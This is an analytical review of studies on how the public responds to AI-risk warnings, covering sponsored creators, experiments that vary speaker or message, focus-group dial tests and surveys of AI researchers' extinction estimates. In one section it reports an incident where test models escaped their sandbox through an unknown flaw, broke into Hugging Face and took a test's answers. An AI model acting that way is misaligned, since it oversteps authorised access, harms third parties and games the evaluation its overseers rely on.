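The experiments on American politics and on China did not test the effect of disclosure by showing people the same video with and without a notice of who paid for it. The Better Internet Initiative paid its fellows, much as campaigners on both sides of the AI debate now pay creators. Chmel and colleagues' results therefore show that sponsored creators can persuade people and earn their trust, but not whether viewers would still have trusted them if a prominent label had disclosed the payment.

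Advertising research has often looked at how connected viewers feel to an influencer without varying disclosure. *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers’ persuasive power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2022) describes a study in which Delia Balaban and colleagues had 190 women watch a Romanian influencer demonstrate a branded hairstyling product. Women who felt more connected to her found her more credible, and those who found her more credible were more inclined to buy the product. But every participant saw the same demonstration, and the researchers did not randomly vary how connected the women felt to her.

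In the study, the influencer's followers felt no closer to her overall than women who did not follow her, though closeness was greater among followers who were already interested in hairstyling. This matters for campaigners who choose creators by audience size. A channel with a million subscribers may have far fewer viewers with any parasocial trust in its host, and trust in a host known for cookery may not extend to AI.

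Before the China experiment began, Incerti and colleagues told all participants that they might see content from the Chinese government. The creators' videos still changed opinions, so a general notice apparently does not cancel a video's effect. A label on the video itself that names the sponsor and its aims might reduce the effect more.

A good test would compare three versions of a video about AI risk: one with no label, one marked "paid partnership", and one that names the sponsor and says what it campaigns for. The researchers would ask separately whether viewers trust the creator and whether they believe the warning, because viewers might admire the creator's openness about the sponsorship and still discount the warning. A fourth group could learn about the sponsor a week later, which would show whether hiding a sponsor reduces trust in the creator as much as the theory of parasocial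 relationships predicts.

### From election issues to AI risk

None of these experiments was about AI. The longest one featured progressive creators, covered issues on which American parties have disagreed for years, and included nobody over 45. There are reasons to expect both larger and smaller effects for warnings about AI.

Effects could be larger because many people have not yet made up their minds about AI. The progressive creators seemed to have more influence on participants who were not Democrats and on those who used social media less. Chmel and colleagues take this as a sign that people with less settled opinions moved further, but their experiment was too small to be sure of this. In early 2025, Americans' views of AI scientists were also much less partisan than their views of climate scientists, so fewer viewers would have a party position to defend against a creator's warning.

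However, the researchers mainly measured what people wanted the government to do and which side they favoured. To accept a warning about existential risk, a viewer has to believe a forecast about machines that do not exist yet. Someone might easily come to support safety tests for AI after watching a creator they like, and still think that human extinction is a fantasy. An experiment on AI would have to measure support for policies separately from belief in the risk.

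Campaigners' videos also differ from the experiment in how much people watch. Participants watched about 60 videos over more than four months, and most of the researchers' results come from people who had a financial incentive to pay attention. One sponsored episode of a science programme provides far less exposure. Fellowships that require creators to spend most of their time on AI provide more, but they may also make a trusted cook or comedian seem like an advocate.

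Chmel and colleagues suspect that their experiment understates creators' influence, because people form stronger bonds with creators they choose than with those they are paid to watch. But long-standing fans may already share a creator's opinions, which leaves less to change, and they may resent a change of subject. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York, which found that loyal followers disengaged from Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. The same could happen to a creator who has never mentioned AI and then announces that it may kill everyone.

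Random assignment also complicates the idea that opinions track evidence. The state of the world was the same for every participant, so the differences in their opinions came from the videos a computer chose for them. Some of those videos contained good evidence, and viewers who changed their minds because of it were reasoning well. But the same method would probably have moved people the other way with conservative creators, just as it made people friendlier to China. Researchers could test whether viewers respond to evidence or only to the person presenting it by having the same creator give a strong argument to some viewers and a weak one to others. If both groups became equally worried about AI, the strength of the argument would have made no difference.

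## Experiments on how audiences respond to AI warnings

A warning about AI can fail because people distrust the speaker or because they find the message implausible. Researchers could separate these causes by giving similar groups the same message from different speakers, but they rarely have. They have tested messages about AI in at least ten studies since late 2022. Only one study changed the speaker while keeping the message almost identical, and it was about AI's effect on the environment, not catastrophe. The others changed the message, changed the speaker and message together, or gave everyone the same warning and compared opinions before and after.

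### The same message from different speakers

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an online experiment with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, while everyone else read one short text with either good or bad news about AI and energy use. The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The bad news was that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of those who read each text were told that it came from scientific research, and the other half that it came from a news article. The two versions of each text differed only in this attribution and a link to the source.

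Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how much each other group's average differed from it.

| Message | From scientific research | From a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Reading the good news rather than the bad news shifted opinions by about 50 points, while changing the source shifted them by 2 points at most. The source clearly affected only one outcome. People who read the good news were somewhat keener on AI-enabled fridges if it came from scientists. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, so chance could easily have produced that result.

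The experiment shows that a bare label such as "a scientist" adds little to a message full of figures. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of Hinton, Altman or a favourite podcaster. Readers did not learn who the scientist or journalist was, so they had no reputation, face or voice to respond to. The news article also reported scientists' findings, which gave both versions some expert authority. And readers could assume that somebody could check a figure for electricity use. They have less to go on besides the speaker when they judge a forecast of human extinction, so the speaker may matter more.

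Brodeur and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. They recruited enough people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is twice the shift that creators produced during the 2024 election.

Still, their result is consistent with findings on other subjects. They cite an experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read on home heating, in which the framing of the message made a difference but the choice among four messengers did not. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, reports something similar for climate change. Some of Kim's 1,435 participants read an article supposedly written by a person, and others read one supposedly written by an AI. The label had no direct effect on whether they accepted the message or supported the policy. Readers found the supposedly human article more credible,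 and Kim's analysis suggests that this made it slightly more persuasive, though something else about the label may have cancelled the benefit.

### Before and after a single warning

Two studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, are now mostly of historical interest. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was only weeks old, the group surveyed ten sets of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each set saw one news item about the danger of AI. The items included a video of Musk, a CNN video whose title named the physicist Stephen Hawking, and articles from Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

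The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of that rise came from the warnings. People who have just watched a video about extinction can guess which answer the researchers hope to see, and some give a different number each time they are asked. Comparing them with people who answered the same questions before and after an unrelated video would have shown how much these factors mattered.

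The CNN video did especially well, and one reader of the summary attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another reader pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. Barrat is a fluent speaker, so his delivery may explain the result instead. Every item had a different speaker, script and format, so the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

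In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. This time it also asked participants whether they trusted the outlet.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 | 1.3 |
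| CNN | Over 80% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | Over 80% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | Over 80% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 62% | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 55% | 4 | 0.9 |

The group concluded that warnings work better in outlets people trust. The figures for concern fit that conclusion, but the estimates of extinction do not fit it well. The Fox News video raised those estimates as much as The Economist did, and the two articles in *Time* were 7 points apart. Yudkowsky's reputation, his arguments or chance might explain his lead. If four of his 50 readers had each raised their estimate by 90 points, that alone would have raised the average by 7 points.

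*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same design with a live audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 answered surveys both before and after. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

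The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, although 61% of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Another 33% gave a higher answer and 7% a lower one. The median rose so far because attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares took the midpoint of each. Once the middle answer moved into the next range, the median rose by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

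Newcomers moved the most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

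We would expect this pattern if people respond to arguments, because hearing a familiar argument again gives them no reason to change their mind. But it would also appear if Soares were simply a compelling speaker and newcomers were easier to impress. The drop among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have led some attendees to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

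Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive and misleading talk could have the same effect. The study had no control group, and Soares was both its co-author and its subject. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, so the results are weak evidence of how the same talk would affect people who would never have attended it.

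### The Hugging Face incident and the dial tests

From July 2026, campaigners could cite a real incident instead of famous people's opinions. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said that AI agents had broken into its systems over a weekend. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents they were. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

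OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards and given them no direct internet access, though they could reach an internal service for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, broke in and took them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

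The incident is good evidence that AI agents will sometimes pursue an assigned goal by means nobody authorised, and that a leading company could not contain them, but not that the models wanted to harm anyone. Poor security may explain the failure of containment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineering contractor at OpenAI, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that such test environments are notoriously insecure and that this one was not truly sealed off. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Better engineering would have made this escape harder but might not contain a more capable system. In late July the public still did not know how long the agents had run, whether they had worked together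 or what instructions they had received.

Engagious, the firm that tested messages for a campaign on AI policy, ran dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one before the full extent of the incident was known and one afterwards. In the first, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

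In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of what had happened to Hugging Face. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had struck the July groups as conjecture or fearmongering seemed plausible to the August groups. Engagious had expected to win people over by starting with familiar worries such as jobs and children, and had not foreseen also needing an example of real harm.

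It is tempting to conclude that events persuade people whom lab leaders cannot. But Engagious made several changes at once, and any of them could have helped:

- It removed the names of Musk, Altman and Amodei. If conservatives disliked hearing from them, a script with no names and no incident might also have done better.
- It admitted openly that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed sceptics by raising their objection first.
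- It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had fallen flat, and argued that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better.
- It ran the second round two to three weeks later, when the news about AI had moved on.

Focus groups are also small, and participants can influence each other if they talk. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was. To find the cause, a researcher would need to test four versions of one script, with the three men's warnings, with the incident, with both and with neither. Compared with the version that had neither, a higher score for the incident version would show that the incident helped, and a lower score for the version with the warnings would show that citing the three men hurt.

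Engagious lists "deception" among the things the model did. OpenAI's account describes a break-in and cheating on a test, but not the model lying to anyone. Participants in August brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suspects that the script's mention of science fiction prompted these references. If participants found the incident convincing because it resembled *Terminator*, they were not judging it on the evidence.

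Participants in the July groups backed all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for crises. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently. The groups also heard an optimistic script about AI and did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

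### Different content

Researchers have learned more about which messages are effective than about which speakers are. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

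The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment showed an increase of only 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

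The question behind these figures is ambiguous because participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone could accept that AI might be able to destroy humanity without thinking it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

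The experiments found little support for the complaint that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. That is a fair reading for individuals who see five headlines, but journalists and legislators have limited time and might still be distracted, which a survey of the public cannot detect.

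Warnings of extinction can raise concern and still be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Seismic Foundation, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four random messages, so they saw each message about three times. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

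Because participants had to choose a worst message every time, the method ranks messages but does not show whether any of them works. The existential messages could have come last and still have worried everyone who read them. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its other messages as best about as often as worst. Better wording might also have raised the score for existential risk.

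Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons for the result. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test examined none of these. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample to the first, since it was full of death and, by their account, changed public opinion. They reply that nuclear war did not seem abstract in 1983 because everyone knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. If so, abstraction is a bigger obstacle than death, and a real incident should make AI warnings easier to accept. Engagious's second round is consistent with that.

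A master's student at the University of Oxford compared emotional tones instead of themes. A quarter of the 1,200 American participants read nothing. The rest read one of three articles, all explaining how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

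However, readers found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one raised it at least as much as the others, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. A campaigner seeking support for a law should therefore write a different article from one trying to make people afraid. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also warned that she had tested too many things at once.

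*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable individuals increased it more than those built on statistics, and readers found them more vivid. This suggests that public concern may not track evidence closely, because one victim's story is usually weaker evidence of the size of a danger than a good statistic.

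Kim's experiment had a more encouraging result. Besides changing the supposed author, Kim varied how articles supported the same claims about climate change in Miami. Some relied on testimony, so readers had to take experts' conclusions on trust, while others explained how scientists had reached those conclusions. Readers were more willing to accept the articles that explained the evidence, mainly because they felt less pressure to agree, but they were no more likely to support the policy.

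Demonstration could work for AI too, but only for some claims. A writer can explain step by step how OpenAI's models got out of their test and what they took, but nobody can demonstrate that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, so that claim still rests on testimony. An honest writer might demonstrate the first and then say plainly which claims are forecasts that go beyond the evidence. No experiment has tested whether readers notice this distinction.

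*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by five public figures without naming the speakers. Among voters nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo's statement that the builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's that AI works against "the working man". Smaller shares agreed with optimistic statements by Altman (38%), Sacks (35%) and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%).

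The institute has publicly opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws, so it had an interest in these results. But hiding the names was a sensible way to find out what people thought of the words alone. The pope's statement may have won because it is hard to object to moral discernment. The survey cannot show whether his name would have raised or lowered the 60%. Toscano and Stone could have found out by showing the names to a random half of their respondents.

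### The missing experiment

To learn how much the speaker affects responses to warnings about AI risk, researchers would need to give people an identical warning under different names. They could use the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, which Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed, and truthfully tell each group of participants about a different signatory. To include a creator, a campaigner or a member of the clergy, they would have to recruit one willing to endorse the same words. The statement is about what the world should prioritise, not how likely extinction is, so a second text with a factual claim would be useful if all the speakers would endorse it.

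The experiment also needs one group that reads the warning with no name attached and another that reads nothing about AI. Comparing these two groups would show the effect of the message itself, and comparing the named and unnamed warnings would show the effect of the name. Without the unnamed version, researchers might find that Hinton did better than Altman but couldn't tell whether Hinton's name had helped or Altman's had hurt.

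Participants would answer separate questions about whether they trust the speaker to act well, whether they believe the warning and which policies they support. They would also say whether they had heard of the speaker, because an unfamiliar name may work no better than no name. With six speakers and the two extra groups, researchers would need about 12,600 people to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, or nearly 17,000 at the start if they expected a quarter to drop out. At the 75 cents per participant that Brodeur and colleagues paid, the first round of payments would total less than $13,000, far below the $100,000 a month mentioned on the Future of Life Institute's form for media projects.

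People can be rational in responding more strongly to one speaker's warning than to another's, since a warning that goes against the speaker's interest can deserve more weight. Researchers could test for this by telling some participants what the speaker stands to gain or lose. This information should change participants' responses if they are judging the speaker's credibility, but not if they are following the speaker out of loyalty.

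The researchers should ask the same questions again three months later, without mentioning the speaker or the warning. Some effects will have faded, but others may have grown, because people can remember a claim after forgetting that it came from someone they distrusted. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A warning from a lab leader might therefore persuade few people at first but more three months later.

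At the end of that second survey, a random half of each group could read about a real finding that weakens the case for the warning, such as a new method that makes AI agents easier to contain. The other half would read something unrelated. If people who had heard the warning from an admired speaker lowered their estimates less than those who had read it without a speaker's name, the speaker would have made the belief harder to correct as well as easier to adopt.

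## How far experts agree, and what telling the public does

Campaigners who have no single speaker that everyone trusts can cite experts as a group instead. Climate campaigners have done this for years by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Researchers call a statement about what share of experts agree on a claim a consensus message. An honest consensus message about AI has to name a claim that experts agree on. Most AI researchers who answer surveys think the danger of catastrophe deserves attention. They agree much less on how large the danger is, and their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades.

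### Who counts as an expert

No profession studies human extinction from AI the way climate scientists study the climate, so each survey had to choose its own experts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive, including those who only apply AI in other fields. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mostly emailed conference authors but added doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, emailed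 authors from three leading conferences and compared their answers with those of 400 American voters.

| Survey | Experts in the results | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | 10% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, published 2024 | 118 | 1.5% |

O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the survey, whether or not they finished it.

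Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Among all the researchers contacted, the true share could be anywhere from just over 10%, if nobody who ignored the survey agreed, to just over 95%, if they all did, though it is very unlikely to be near either end. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that it would not appeal mainly to worried researchers, offered $50 for taking part, and found no large bias when they looked for one. Still, journalists should report the figure as "70% of those who answered".

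The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys the same panel every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. This can show whether people change their minds, which a single survey cannot. The institute compares experts, who include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, with the public and with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. But the institute chose the panel, and its summaries of the 2026 results don't include a response rate.

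### Does the danger deserve attention?

Support for more safety research is the clearest agreement in these surveys, but Grace and colleagues defined such research broadly. They included work on making AI systems easier to understand as well as work on existential risk, so a researcher could want more of it without worrying about extinction. They also asked about the alignment problem, which they summarised as the worry that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

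Field asked about catastrophe more directly. In his survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares total 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe may want colleagues to work on it and still think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

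Field found that opinions clustered into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Respondents in the first camp knew less about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. That advice assumes that learning about the danger makes researchers worry, but researchers who are already worried may have more reason to read about it.

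The Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence appeal on extinction from May 2023, does not show that experts agree on the level of risk, because it does not give one. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 AI experts and public figures signed it, and lists it among assessments of the level of risk from advanced AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might sign the statement, while someone who puts it at 10% might refuse for fear of drawing attention away from another issue.

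Signatures cannot measure consensus because they count only people who agree. There is no record of how many people read the statement and decided not to sign. Even if all 350 signatories had been AI researchers, they would have made up less than 2% of the roughly 21,800 authors whose names Grace and colleagues collected for a single year. Most of the other 98% were probably never asked to sign, so their missing signatures do not mean that they disagreed. The list does show that some of the most accomplished people in the field, including Hinton and Bengio, take the danger seriously enough to say so in public.

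The surveys do not support the claim, sometimes made in the press, that most experts see no scientific support for warnings of extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, with extinction as the example. In Field's, fewer than half thought that catastrophic risks were overstated.

A weaker version of the press claim is easier to defend. None of these surveys asked whether the warnings have scientific support, and a researcher who answers "5%" may be reporting a hunch. Grace and colleagues write that there are "no established methods" for making such judgements well. They found that 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. So a journalist could truthfully write that many AI researchers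 think the public worries for bad reasons, and that most of them still see a real chance of disaster.

O'Donovan and colleagues seem to offer better evidence for the press claim. When they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. But somebody who sees a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about the misinformation they see every day. The answers also varied widely, and the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 11% of them. Another 4% named alignment and control, which was counted separately from existential risk. Together those two categories could make up 7%, about the same share as jobs.

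### How large is the danger?

Grace and colleagues gave different groups of respondents three versions of a question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
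| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The mean is three times as high on the first version because some people gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so a quarter of respondents must have put the chance at 19% or more, while another quarter put it at 5% or less. Newspapers could correctly cite the same survey as showing that experts see a 1 in 20 chance of extinction, using the median, or a 1 in 6 chance, using the mean.

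In the third row, the group asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, as a similar group had in 2022. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind and produced one when asked.

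Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that the way a question is asked doesn't affect them.

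O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind Grace and colleagues' survey focuses on existential risk. Their objection applies more strongly to quoting the 5% by itself than to the survey, because Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers and warned that experts in AI are not experts in forecasting. Without numbers, it would also be hard to see how far apart researchers are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and LeCun could both say that the future of AI is uncertain, but Field cites Yampolskiy as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun as thinking it is effectively zero.

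For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. Panellists thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale.

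Forecasters consider extinction less likely than this kind of catastrophe, so a 10% chance of catastrophe should not be read as a 10% chance of extinction. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of the century and a 3% chance of extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.38%, respectively.

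The experts' figure for extinction was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their predictions on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts in that comparison included specialists in climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

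### How soon could it arrive?

Survey questions are usually about when AI will match or surpass humans, not when it will become dangerous. AI can reach that level without becoming dangerous, and it can do serious harm long before it surpasses people at everything. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of a smaller harm that has already happened.

The date by which experts expect human-level AI has moved back and forth. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began in 2012, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Grace and colleagues' surveys, which used a more demanding definition, put the 50% date at 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date moved 13 years earlier in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Researchers might have been responding to evidence, or they might have been caught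 up in the same excitement as everyone else.

Wording also affects these forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

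In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050 for an affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes that such an AI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the two answers together give a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that such an AI exists, so panellists had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. The institute had to correct its first report on the panel after readers noticed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

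The panel's forecasts may have been too slow. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The longest such task at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase experts had expected by the end of the year.

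### Voters see more danger than experts

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts and voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both measures, and thought existential risks were more likely. Yet the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would be much more damaging if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks, while only 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies. Voters were more eager than experts to slow AI development.

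With so few experts replying, this comparison would be weak by itself, but other studies found the same pattern. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and gave risks less weight relative to benefits when they judged AI overall. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public.

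An audience that chooses to hear a warning can hold views even further from the experts'. Kestin and Soares asked an audience at Harvard a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey, and the median answer before the talk was ten times the median among the researchers in that survey. Some of that gap may come from the changed wording and the two years between the surveys.

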